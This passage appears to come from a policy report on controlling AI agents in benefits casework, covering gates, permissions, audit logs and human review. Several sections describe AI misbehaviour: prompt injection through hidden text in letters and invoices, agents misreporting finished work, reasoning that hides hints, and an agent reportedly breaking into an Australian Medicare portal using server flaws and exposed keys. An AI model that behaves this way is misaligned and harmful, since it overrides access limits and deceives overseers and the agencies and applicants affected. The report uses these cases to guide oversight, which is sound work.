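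STAGE improved compliance by more than these figures show. On the longest card disputes, the single agent reached the right outcome without attempting a forbidden action in 72% to 77% of runs. But it missed at least one required step in every run, so its strict success rate was zero. STAGE's strict success rate on the same cases was 70% to 91%.

Dividing the work into small tasks and controlling it with code both helped. When Claude Haiku received the whole policy at every task, its pass^3 on card disputes fell from 90% to 16%, lower than the single agent's. When the model rather than the code chose the next task, pass^3 fell to 34%.

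The researchers tested only low-cost models. Outsiders cannot repeat the banking tests because the policies and cases are confidential. The researchers also did not measure how much work it takes to build the graph and update it when a policy changes. For a benefits agency whose rules change every year, that work could cost more than running the model.

Both research teams also used τ²-bench's telecom tasks, so a rough comparison is possible:

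| Design | Tasks completed on every attempt | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rules as text | 25% to 33% | None |
| PolicyGuide | 67.5% (GPT-5.4, four attempts) | $0.56 per task |
| STAGE | 57.5% to 92.5% (four cheaper models, three attempts) | From almost nothing to $0.27 per task |

STAGE's highest score is better than PolicyGuide's, but STAGE had to succeed only three times in a row, while PolicyGuide had to succeed four times. It is safer to conclude that either design can double the share of tasks an agent gets right every time.

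### Stopping a forbidden action

An office can also leave the procedure to the agent and add a gate, which is code that checks each tool call before it takes effect. In the refund test by Stettler and colleagues, agents without a gate paid refunds too early in 9 of 30 runs when they saw every tool and in 18 of 30 when a coordinator passed the work to specialists. With a gate that required both offers first, there were no early refunds in the two setups where the researchers tried it.

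In the role-based setup, the gate blocked a refund in 12 runs, and the agent went on to complete a valid refund in only 8 of them. An office that uses gates needs somewhere to send stuck cases, or an applicant may wait for a decision that no one is working on.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) builds gates automatically from written policies. The gates rely on tool results and the user's messages, never on the agent's own account of what it has done. Each check takes microseconds and uses no language model. With a small open-weight model as the agent, the share of record-changing calls that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on τ²-bench's airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on its retail tasks.

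The agent also completed airline tasks more consistently. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that a gate can have this effect because a forbidden change may ruin a case beyond repair, and blocking it gives the agent another chance to finish properly. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) extends gates to cases shared by several agents, where what one agent has read may determine what another is allowed to do.

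Gates work only if they receive the right facts. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested three safeguards on the same airline and retail tasks. One checked the evidence before a change, one asked the agent to correct a rejected change, and one stopped the case and passed it to a person. None significantly reduced forbidden changes. In the cases Im traced, the safeguards rejected valid requests because they worked from a summary that left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity.

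Im also compared ways of detecting such errors afterwards. Human reviewers had confirmed 11 runs in which the agent changed a record it should have left alone. A language model that read the conversations approved 10 or 11 of these runs because the agent was polite and the conversation ended smoothly. A stronger model approved six. A simple rule caught all 11 by checking whether the task called for a change and whether one had occurred. However, applying the rule requires the test's answer key, and an office rarely knows in advance whether a case should end in a change.

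### Turning a procedure into checks

Software can enforce a written procedure only after someone has translated it into code. Governments that adopt "rules as code" publish a version of a law or policy that a computer can run. Language models can now draft such translations, and MANTRA shows how software can check them for mistakes. Anand and colleagues built MANTRA to create tests for agents, but an office could use similar checks on its own procedures.

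MANTRA describes what an agent did as a numbered list of tool calls, with t₁ as the first call, t₂ as the second, and so on. "Identity check before payment" could then mean either of two things:

- **Every payment needs an earlier check.** For every j where tⱼ is a payment, there is some i < j where tᵢ is an identity check.
- **There must be a check followed by a payment.** There are some i < j where tᵢ is an identity check and tⱼ is a payment.

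They sound alike, but they give different results:

| What the agent did | Every payment needs an earlier check | There must be a check followed by a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Checked, then paid | Passes | Passes |
| Paid, then checked | Fails | Fails |
| Paid nothing, because the applicant was ineligible | Passes | Fails |
| Paid, checked, then paid again | Fails | Passes |

A benefits office would want the first version, because the second treats a correct denial as an error and accepts a payment to someone whose identity nobody had checked. The first version must also require that both calls concern the same applicant and that the check succeeded. Otherwise, the agent could check the wrong person or pay after a failed check.

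To find gaps like these, MANTRA has a language model translate the manual twice, once as a list of checks for a particular case and once as a description of what must be true before each tool call and what changes after it. A solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy logical formulas, then looks for a series of calls that is acceptable under one version but not the other.

In one case, a manual required staff to check the stock before assigning a warehouse worker to fetch an item. The first list of checks required both actions but didn't specify their order. The solver found a sequence that assigned the worker first, and MANTRA added the missing rule.

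After five rounds of repair and a final review by the researchers, 285 of 703 generated cases remained. Many of the others might have passed with more rounds. The disagreements that the software could not resolve arose mainly where the manual was ambiguous, and MANTRA can pass these to a person. The method could miss a misreading that appears in both translations, though the researchers found none when they inspected the accepted cases.

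### What code cannot settle

#### Errors in translation

Language models that translate policy into code make mistakes that would be obvious to a clerk. Yu and colleagues found that 37% of the draft rules for the airline and 13% of those for the retailer could not work as written. One rule, meant to implement "authenticate the user before any action", blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the user. That included the tools that look up a customer's identity, so no conversation could proceed. Another required the customer's approval before the agent could check a flight's status.

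Simple automatic tests caught these faults, but a rule can run without errors and still produce the wrong result. One of the researchers' gates lets an agent pay only accounts that the user has named or that appear in past transactions. This protects users from documents that trick an agent into paying a stranger. But when a user asked the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, the gate refused the legitimate payment because the account number appeared only in the bill.

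#### Ambiguous and conflicting rules

Sometimes a policy is too ambiguous to determine what the code should enforce. The airline's policy required the customer to confirm changes, but it was unclear whether one "yes" could cover several. The unguarded agent broke the rules in 66.3% of its changes if each one needed its own "yes", and in 36.8% if one "yes" could cover several. The agent's behavior was the same in both counts, so nearly half of the violations under the stricter reading depended on how the researchers interpreted one sentence.

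Two rules can also conflict. *interwhen* (2026) translates policies into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A failed proof can show that no action would satisfy all the rules, but it can't show which rule should take priority.

*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes how IBM's CUGA agent handles conflicts between policies. Its designers give policies priorities, and rules that block a request come before those that advise the agent. But when several rules match a request by meaning, a language model chooses among them. In an office, the right choice may depend on which rule has greater legal force, so a person with the authority to interpret the policy should make that choice in advance.

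#### Standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule fixes the answer once the facts are known, while a standard, such as "reasonable" or "good cause", leaves part of the decision to whoever applies it. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) gives an example of a rule for an in-car assistant: when the air conditioning comes on, close any window that is more than 20% open. If the four windows are open 25%, 100%, 0% and 10%, the software closes the first two, and no one has to judge what counts as open.

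A SNAP worker who estimates income from "the best available information" has to use judgment. An office could replace that phrase with a rule that payslips must be no more than 30 days old, which code could apply identically to everyone. But the code would reject Reyes's three-month-old payslip even if no better evidence existed, so the office would have changed the policy rather than just put the existing one into code. The law may also require an official to use discretion, and then the office cannot make that change for convenience.

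Code can still enforce the procedure around a standard. It can require the agent to contact the employer and search the wage database before proposing an estimate, then to record the evidence it used and pass the case to a worker. CUGA has a similar feature that pauses risky tool calls until a person approves them. These measures make it more likely that someone considers the right evidence, but they cannot ensure that the judgement is sound.

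### Fixed code or room to judge

The strongest reason to use fixed code is that agents often fail by skipping steps, which code can prevent. Fixed code also treats identical cases the same way once the facts are established, as states are expected to do when they apply their own policies under SNAP. It lets an office use cheaper models too, since STAGE brought some of them above 90% on procedures where a single agent usually failed.

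However, Luo and colleagues warn that an error in the graph makes the system enforce the wrong procedure every time. A misread rule in the graph harms everyone the rule applies to, while an agent that misreads the rule in one case out of twenty harms one applicant in twenty. Michigan's unemployment fraud system showed how far an automated error can spread. But staff can find a coded rule, correct it once and work out which past cases it affected, which is much harder with an agent that makes different mistakes on different days.

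Agents need room to use judgment when a case does not fit the procedure. An applicant may answer two questions in one letter or report a change halfway through. A graph can handle these cases only if its designers expected them. Otherwise, the case stops or follows the wrong path. The blocked refunds that agents never completed and the bill payment that the gate blocked are small examples of the problems this causes.

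Better models may also need less control. PolicyGuide raised pass^4 on airline tasks by 16 percentage points for GPT-5.4 but by only 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which started from a much higher score. On 26 back-office tasks, CUGA's policy system raised the success rate by 37.7 points for GPT-4.1 and 18.5 for Claude Opus 4.5. In the refund tests, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 passed all 15 of their runs with every tool visible and no gate.

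Fifteen runs are too few to justify removing a gate from payments. A model that followed the policy only 82% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of passing all 15. A gate on a clear rule costs almost nothing to run, so an office has little to gain by relying on the model alone. A full graph costs more and makes most sense for long procedures with a fixed order and many cases.

In the Reyes case, code could set the filing date, hold the file open for the ten days she has to send proof, and block any decision before the interview. It could also stop the agent from recording a missed interview as a refusal to cooperate. The model could read the payslip, compare it with the form, and write to ask who else lives at the address. The eligibility worker, rather than the code or the model, should decide whether a three-month-old payslip is good enough, and would receive a list of everything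 the agent had tried.

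## What an agent may touch and what record it leaves

An office can split a case between an agent, ordinary code and an eligibility worker, but it can enforce that split only if its other systems refuse requests outside the agent's part. Those systems accept or refuse a request based on the credential sent with it, such as a password or digital key. An agent's powers therefore depend more on its credentials than on its written instructions.

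### Whose name is on an action

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it log in as a member of staff. Agents often work this way, for example when they use a website through a browser, and according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) the website cannot detect that an agent is using it. If the agent denies Dana Reyes's application, the log shows the name of a worker who may never have opened her file. The agent can also do anything the worker can do in every case the worker can access.

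*Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that agents should have their own identity and not impersonate users. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), such an identity lets other parties check whom they are dealing with, investigators trace an action to a particular agent, and operators step in when an agent malfunctions.

If an agent has its own permanent account, the log names the agent but not the person who set it to work, and the account needs access to every file that any worker might assign. A worker with no right to open a neighbour's file could then ask the agent to open it. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own powers for someone who lacks them.

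A short-lived permission for one task avoids both problems. *AI Identity* (2026) describes how this works with a token, a digital pass that other systems can verify:

1. The worker logs in and receives a token that proves who she is.
2. The agent sends her token and its own credential to an authorization server.
3. The server issues a new token that lists the worker and the agent in separate fields.
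4. The agent presents the new token with its request, so the benefits system can check and record both names.

| How the agent gets access | Whom the log names | What a mistake or a stolen credential can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed staff account | The worker | Everything the worker can do |
| Its own permanent account | The agent | Every case the office might give it |
| Short-lived permission for one task | The agent and the worker | That task, until the permission expires |

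The last row assumes that the permission has narrow limits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns against letting software infer an agent's authority from the conversation and recommends an explicit permission that limits the data, operations, time, purpose and any further delegation. In the Reyes case, a permission might let the agent read the son's wage record until Friday, for this application only, but not pass that right to another agent.

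An agent does not need to hold any passwords. In some designs surveyed in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), an intermediary keeps them, checks that the agent's permission covers a request and carries out the operation itself. The agent therefore cannot leak the passwords, but it can still make bad requests within its permission.

Spending limits need extra care because an agent can send several requests simultaneously. Suppose an agent may pay out $1,000 a day and submits two $600 payments at once. Each is below the limit, so a system that checks them separately could approve both. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving the first $600 before issuing a credential for that payment. Only $400 would then remain, so the second payment would fail. Each credential would also work only once.

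#### Long cases and chains of agents

Permissions are harder to manage when a case lasts for weeks. The son's employer might reply on day 20, when the worker who started the case is on leave or has left the agency. The Singapore Consensus calls for a clear policy on whether an agent's credentials then expire, transfer to someone else or need new authorisation. The Government of Canada advises its departments to pause, reassign or deactivate a departing employee's agents unless another named person explicitly takes them over.

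Tracing an action is even harder when agents delegate to each other. Reyes's worker might start an agent that calls a second agent to read the payslip, and the second might call a third to search the wage database. *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that lets every system in such a chain verify which person started it. Until one exists, an office that must trace each action to a person has good reason to use one agent per case, or to keep every hand-off inside systems it controls.

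### Permissions for the twelve steps

In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies published joint guidance on AI agents. The risks it lists include accountability gaps and privilege escalation, in which a system gains more power than its owner meant to give it (CISA, 2026). The guidance recommends starting with lower-risk tasks, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

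Within a single case, least privilege means giving the agent only the data and powers that its current step needs. For Reyes's application, an office could divide the steps like this:

| Permission | Steps | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Read the form (1), check completeness (4), gather evidence (6) | This file only, and wage records only for people in the household |
| Draft | Write to the employer (part of 5), settle the household (8) and the income (9), decide (10), notify (11) | Nothing takes effect until a worker accepts it |
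| Commit | Record the filing date (2), write to Reyes (part of 5), book the interview (7), register the appeal (12) | Code supplies the filing date, and the agent cannot reject or close an appeal |
| Commit in one direction | Check for urgent need (3) | The agent may put a case on the fast track, but a worker confirms the normal one |

Step 5 appears twice because its two letters carry different risks. The letter asking Reyes for a payslip tells her nothing new about herself, but the one to her son's employer may reveal that his household has applied for benefits, and that disclosure can't be undone.

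The urgent-need check works in one direction because a household that the agent wrongly leaves on the normal track may go without food for weeks, while one that it wrongly puts on the fast track just gets an early decision.

Read access also needs limits. If the agent could search the wage database freely, it could look up the lodger, who has not applied for anything and may not belong to the household. The office could limit wage searches to people a worker has confirmed as household members. Part of step 8 would then have to be settled before step 6, so restricting the agent's access can change the order of the work.

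### Why one agent should not prepare and approve a payment

Many offices do not let the person who prepares a payment also approve it. Under this separation of duties, one mistake or one dishonest employee is not enough to send money to the wrong place.

Suppose an agent handles invoices for a city, and an invoice from a regular supplier shows a new bank account. If the agent can update the supplier's details, prepare the payment and approve it, a forged invoice is enough to send the money to a stranger. Every entry would look normal because the payment would match the account the agent had just saved. An approver with separate access could compare the invoice with the old account and phone the supplier.

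Using a second agent as the approver gives the office two sets of credentials, but both agents may make the same mistakes. If they run on the same model and rely on the same summary, the second may accept all of the first's errors. The approver should therefore work from the original documents. Ordinary code can handle the simplest checks, such as whether the bank account has changed and whether the same credential prepared and approved the payment.

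In benefits work, a rule that covers only payments would miss the mistake that harmed Reyes, because the person who approves payments would never see a denial. An office that wants to protect applicants as well as its budget needs the same separation for denials.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Agents that handle cases have to read what strangers send them, which exposes them to prompt injection. A language model receives the office's instructions and the contents of a letter as text in the same prompt. It usually treats the letter as information, but it may follow a sentence in the letter that looks like an instruction.

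An applicant's letter could include white text on a white background, invisible to a clerk, stating that the office has already verified her income. An invoice could contain instructions for the agent to use a different bank account, and a web page could contain instructions to send the contents of the file elsewhere. The applicant might not know about the hidden text if someone else filled in the form for her.

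Offices can use several defences together, because each leaves a gap:

| Defence | What it does | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to treat outside text as data | Makes the agent less likely to obey the letter | The model may still obey it |
| A filter for suspicious wording | Removes known tricks before the agent reads them | It misses new wording and may stop an honest letter that asks the office to ignore an earlier form |
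| Fewer tools | Leaves the agent that reads letters unable to pay or delete anything | The agent can still pass on a false fact |
| A gate that checks trusted records | Blocks payments to unknown accounts | It can block a legitimate payment too |

The Government of Canada recommends treating outside text as data and testing agents with hostile content before launch. These tests show whether known attacks work, but attackers can keep trying new ones.

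Stettler and colleagues tested the effect of removing tools in a related situation, in which the pressure came openly from the user. After an ordinary support request, the user told the agent to delete some accounts urgently and claimed that a manager had approved it verbally. Six models each faced this request ten times under every arrangement:

| Arrangement | Runs in which the agent behaved safely |
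|---|---|
| One agent with every tool | 58.3% |
| Specialist agents, including an administrator | 95% |
| Specialist agents, with the administrator out of reach | 100% |
| One agent limited to a support role | 100% |

A run counted as safe only if the agent left the accounts alone and also refused the request or passed it to someone else, so not every other run ended in deletion. The researchers' company sells the last arrangement as a product, but specialist agents did equally well once the administrator was out of reach. In both arrangements, the agent could not access the tools for deleting accounts.

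Removing tools does not protect the agent's judgement. Hidden text might cause an agent to understate the hours Reyes's son works and draft an income estimate that is too low, without making a forbidden tool call. Someone would have to compare the estimate with evidence from another source, such as the employer or the wage database, to find the error.

### What an office can undo

The Canadian guide adds two principles for agents to the government's existing rules on generative AI. Bounded autonomy means setting tight limits on an agent's data, tools and permissions before it starts, and showing users a short list of what it can and cannot do. Recoverability means staff can pause or stop the agent and return its work to a safe state. The stop mechanism has to be outside the agent. Under the guide, departments should also design for the possibility that someone will eventually compromise an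 agent or its credentials.

The guide gives an illustrative example of an agent that drafts replies to service requests and sends each request to the right team. It is only supposed to draft, but when demand surges it starts closing requests, because some reply and routing actions in the ticket system automatically mark them as resolved. Some clients get incomplete service, and employees have to reopen their cases.

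The agent in this example can cause harm with a permission that looks harmless, because routing a ticket has a further consequence in the ticket system. Benefits systems may contain similar links. For instance, entering an income figure might trigger an automatic letter. Before an office permits an agent to take an action, it needs to know what else that action will trigger.

The guide's recommended version limits the agent to a short list of actions, which excludes sending replies and changing a ticket's status. If the agent tries anything resembling closing a ticket, it pauses and alerts staff, who have a stop button and a tested way to reopen cases. The agent in this version still triggers closures during a surge, and the guide does not explain how it can do so without the power to change a ticket's status. Staff recover because they planned for the limits to fail, which is a good argument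 for both limiting an agent's actions and preparing to reverse them.

Not every action is as easy to reverse as closing a ticket:

| Action | Can the office reverse it? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Draft an income estimate | Yes, by deleting the draft | Nothing |
| Rebook an interview | Usually | Reyes may already have asked for time off work |
| Enter a wrong income | Yes, if the system keeps the old value | Other systems may have copied the wrong figure |
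| Deny the application | Yes, on paper | The household goes without help until the correction |
| Pay the wrong account | Only if someone recovers the money | A loss to the office or a debt for the recipient |
| Send a file to a stranger | No | The stranger knows what was in it |

Undoing an agent's action changes the record but may not repair the action's effects outside the computer. When an action cannot be fully reversed, the Government of Canada suggests previews, human approval and a prepared way to correct the result, such as withdrawing a letter or notifying the people affected. It also recommends a legal review to identify cases where an office should not use an agent.

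IBM's CUGA agent has two safeguards against destructive actions. In a demonstration by Shlomov and colleagues, a user asks the agent to delete every contact in a customer database, and a rule stops the request before the agent receives it. The researchers then simulate a reworded request that gets past this rule. The agent writes code to delete a database, but the software finds the destructive tool call in the code and waits for a person to confirm it. An office can set the system to approve such actions automatically, which would remove this protection. The demonstration does not measure how often the second check would catch what the first one misses.

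### What an execution record must hold

If Reyes appeals, the hearing will need to know how the office arrived at her son's income. Running the agent again would not answer that, because it may handle the same file differently a second time. The office needs an execution record made when the agent worked on the case:

| What to keep | In the Reyes case | What it lets an investigator establish |
|---|---|---|
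| Identities and permissions | The agent, the worker and the limits of each permission | Who was responsible, and whether the agent stayed within its powers |
| Versions | The model, its instructions and the policy manual in use that day | Whether a later change explains a different result |
| What the agent read | The payslip, and any shortened version of the file | Whether it had the right facts in front of it |
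| Tool calls, including failed and blocked ones | The wage search that found nothing recent | What it tried before falling back on an old payslip |
| The result | The income estimate, the rule applied and the evidence cited | Whether the evidence supports the estimate |
| Human actions | The worker's approval and any corrections | Which parts a person changed or accepted |

In long cases, some agents work from a shortened version of the file, which is easy to overlook. If that version left out the date on a payslip, the original in the case file would still be complete, so checking it would not reveal the cause of the agent's mistake.

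The Government of Canada recommends keeping the log in a system that the agent cannot change. Otherwise the agent might overwrite it by accident or because of an injected instruction. Having the benefits system record each tool call is also safer than relying on the agent to describe what it did, since agents in the refund tests often described an offer without recording it. Stettler and colleagues point out that dividing work among several agents makes a case harder to trace from beginning to end, because each agent works in a separate session.

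#### The conflict with privacy

A complete record also duplicates the applicant's personal information. To limit this, the Canadian guide recommends that departments log the tool's name, the time, the outcome and the type of information sent for each tool call. They should log the actual values only when oversight, security or the integrity of the programme requires it.

In the Reyes case, a log without values might show that the agent searched the wage database at 2 pm for one person and got a result, but not whether that person was the son or the lodger. An investigator would need the name to tell whether the agent had looked up someone it should not have. But if the log holds names and wages, everyone who can read it learns about the finances of people who may never have applied for benefits.

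An office can reduce the conflict by storing a reference to each document instead of a copy. The reference should include a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the document's contents, so that staff can check whether anyone has altered it. Staff who monitor the agent could then see that it read a payslip without seeing the wage, while an appeals officer could open the original.

This works only if the office keeps the document for as long as someone may need to reconstruct the decision. If it deletes the payslip after a year and Reyes's case reaches a court in the second year, the log will refer to a document that no longer exists. Keeping everything forever would prevent this, but a thief could then steal far more. An office has to set one retention period for both the log and the documents, long enough to cover appeals, and suspend deletion when a dispute begins.

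### Why an agent's stated reasons are weak evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act or explain it afterwards. CUGA, for example, gives a justification and a confidence score when it chooses between matching policies. But a model can produce a convincing explanation that leaves out what actually changed its answer, so a record that stores these explanations may not contain the real reasons for a decision. This matters especially where the law requires an office to give reasons.

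In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

Some hints presented the answer as information that the model had obtained through unauthorised access. Claude's explanations mentioned these hints 41% of the time and R1's 19%. The office equivalent would be an agent that bases its estimate on the lodger's wages but cites only the payslip. Both models are now old and the percentages may not hold for current ones, but the experiment shows why an office cannot assume that an agent's explanation is complete.

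Tests from 2026 show that agents' accounts of their own actions can also be wrong. In χ-Bench, the healthcare test, some agents reported that they had finished a care plan the system had never accepted. An office can catch such errors by comparing the agent's report with the log of its tool calls. It can't check the agent's stated reasons this way, because the log shows which documents the agent opened but not how much each one influenced the result.

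An office can test whether a fact affected an agent's output by changing that fact in a copy of the case and running the agent again. For example, if it suspects that a lodger's wages affected an estimate, it can remove them from the copy. It should run both versions many times, since the estimate may vary even when the file stays the same. A consistent difference would show that the wages mattered, whatever the agent's explanation said. This takes more work than reading the explanation, and the result applies only to the model and instructions tested.

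For a single decision, the worker can check whether the payslip and the rule support the estimate instead of relying on the agent's explanation. That check can justify the result even if nobody knows exactly how the model reached it. Finding out whether the agent treats similar applicants differently for reasons it never mentions requires comparing many cases.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

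In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a government system without permission. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model, without the full safeguards of its public products, by having it answer research questions from published statistics rather than handle cases for an agency. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that one task was to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

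The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by the agency Services Australia, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read internal files, retrieved statistics and wrote its own files to the server. OpenAI says the agent did not access individual patient records and was looking for the spending figure throughout.

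Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to show how slowly the news travelled:

| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal at about 4 or 5 am |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public |
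| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability |

The prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. OpenAI had found it only because a separate breach in July, at the AI company Hugging Face, led it to review billions of earlier runs. OpenAI's records were detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent did, but nobody noticed the breach for almost two months. An execution record helps to stop an agent only if a person or software checks it while the agent is still working.

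OpenAI's accounts of the breach also conflict. In the September email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials. In the later public statement, which Gibson quotes, it said the agent had retrieved credentials, among other things. Either the email was wrong or OpenAI learned more afterwards. An agency that had acted on the email alone might have seen no need to change its passwords.

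The same review found activity at three other Australian bodies. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how a model used login credentials embedded in a public crime map in New South Wales to retrieve system settings and logs. In Victoria, agents used an exposed access key. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, they tried and failed to get around access controls, and what they downloaded appears to have been public.

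A list of permitted tools would not have been enough to prevent this, because an agent with web access can use any security weaknesses and exposed access keys it finds. Its owner also has to restrict which sites and networks it can reach. Gibson reports that OpenAI has since added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring. Agencies that don't use agents still have to secure their public websites against other people's agents.

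In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and for how it handled the response. In November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), companies would have to notify the government quickly when a model acts against its developer's intentions, and would face financial penalties that the government has yet to specify.

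## What human review catches and how much of it is needed

Permission limits and execution records both depend on human review, in which a person checks an agent's proposed or completed action and can change or stop it. Permission limits leave many actions waiting for a worker's approval, and an execution record helps only if someone reads it. Few offices have enough staff to check everything, so offices need an oversight policy, a rule for which cases or actions a person must check and when.

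### Four ways to review an agent's work

| Form of review | In the Reyes case | What it can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | A worker accepts the income estimate before it enters the record | Any harmful action that the worker recognises | So many requests that the worker stops reading them |
| Review of the finished case | A worker reads the whole file before the denial goes out | A wrong decision, but not a letter the agent has already sent | An early mistake may be hard to see in a tidy file |
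| Escalation of doubtful cases | The agent passes the case on because the payslip is three months old | Errors in the cases that the rule selects | Errors that raise no doubt go through |
| Random audit afterwards | An auditor rechecks a sample of last month's decisions | Repetition of an error, once the office knows about it | The applicant has already lost the benefit |

Approving every action soon takes a lot of staff time. If an office divided the Reyes case into reading, drafting and committing, as described earlier, a worker would have to give six approvals, five to accept drafts and one to confirm that the case was not urgent. Ten thousand such cases would require 60,000 approvals, or 1,000 hours at one minute each. A worker can hardly open the payslip behind an income estimate in one minute, let alone check it.

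Escalation takes less staff time, but it works only if the triggers select the right cases. Some triggers are facts that ordinary code can check, such as the age of a payslip or a disagreement between two wage records. Others rely on the agent's reported confidence. An office can also combine forms of review, for example by having a worker approve every denial, escalating cases with old payslips and auditing a sample of the rest.

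### What reviewers miss

A reviewer helps only if she notices that the agent is wrong. People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should make them doubt it, a tendency called automation bias. A reviewer may therefore approve a wage that the payslip contradicts, or miss a second employer because the agent did not flag one.

The most relevant evidence comes from the randomised trial of chatbot advice that Nava helped to run with 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when the advice was wrong. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, on topics where federal audits often find errors. Thirty-one worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with every question. The researchers decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong. Some caseworkers saw no wrong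 suggestions, while others saw 21.

Caseworkers who answered alone got 49% of the questions right, and those with the most accurate chatbots got 76%. To isolate the effect of bad advice, the researchers looked at the 35 questions that came with a wrong suggestion for at least some participants:

| Questions | Right answers with no suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
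|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Wrong suggestions lowered caseworkers' accuracy most on easy questions, which most caseworkers could have answered without help. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain. Across all 35, caseworkers who were given a wrong suggestion answered correctly only 18.5% of the time.

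The caseworkers could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. Their estimates of its accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04), and they followed its suggestions about equally often whether it was accurate or not. They also rejected a lot of good advice, getting 35% of the hard questions wrong even when every suggestion was correct. The median time per question was about the same with suggestions (37 seconds) as without them (38 seconds).

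Reviewers in an office should do better than this because they can open the policy manual or the payslip, whereas Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to look anything up. The trial is therefore a better guide to review done from memory, or without time to check, than to careful review. The caseworkers in the trial also worked for non-profits and dealt with many programmes, so they knew less about SNAP than the state employees who decide applications.

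Some groups are less likely than others to follow bad advice from an AI system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task in which an AI system gave advice. When the advice was wrong on an easy item, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The comparison does not show whether training, selection or something else explains the difference.

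### When reviewers do catch mistakes

Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did notice when their software was wrong. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that condenses hundreds of items from government records into a risk score from 1 to 20. For the families it rates most at risk, the tool labels an investigation mandatory, and a worker who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval to override it.

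The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong values, often zeros, into the tool, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

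Unlike the caseworkers in Los Angeles, these workers had their own evidence, because they knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records. They also had the authority to disagree. Access to evidence is the most plausible explanation for the different results, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. The faulty scores were also usually close to the correct ones. Because a recalculated score is still only a prediction, the study cannot show that every override was right for the child.

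The kind of task may affect whether reviewers accept bad advice or ignore good advice. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, researchers have mostly studied the first mistake, called automation bias, in tasks with a knowable answer, such as monitoring a cockpit or diagnosing a patient. They have mostly studied the second in predictions about what people will do. Much of casework has knowable answers, such as the wage on a payslip, so an office should probably worry more about reviewers who accept too much.

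Reviewers can also miss errors that fit what they already believe. *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, found that Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuition. The experiment suggests that officers can correct a faulty system when it contradicts their beliefs, but not when it reflects their prejudices. A caseworker who already suspects that an applicant is hiding income may approve an agent's inflated income estimate without opening the file.

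#### What an office can change

The simplest improvement is to show the worker the evidence. She can check a proposed wage at a glance if the payslip is beside it, but is more likely to take the figure on trust if she sees only the agent's summary.

An office can also ask the worker to decide before she sees the agent's answer. Green (2021) reports in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that this has improved joint decisions in experiments. But a worker who has to estimate the income herself saves little time by having an agent, so an office might use this method only for the most important judgement in a case, or for a random share of cases.

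De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely more on software, and one in which people relied on it less when they had to answer for their decisions. *Computer Says No* (2021) also cites evidence that a lower mental load reduces automation bias. An office that raises its reviewers' daily quota may therefore get more approvals without catching more errors.

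An office should not count on an agent's stated reasons to alert a reviewer to a wrong recommendation. Explanations had no effect on the Dutch officers' trust in the system. Green cites other studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, including one where the explanations had nothing to do with how the software worked. Training reduces some forms of automation bias, but Green finds that it does not eliminate the bias.

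### Green's case against relying on reviewers

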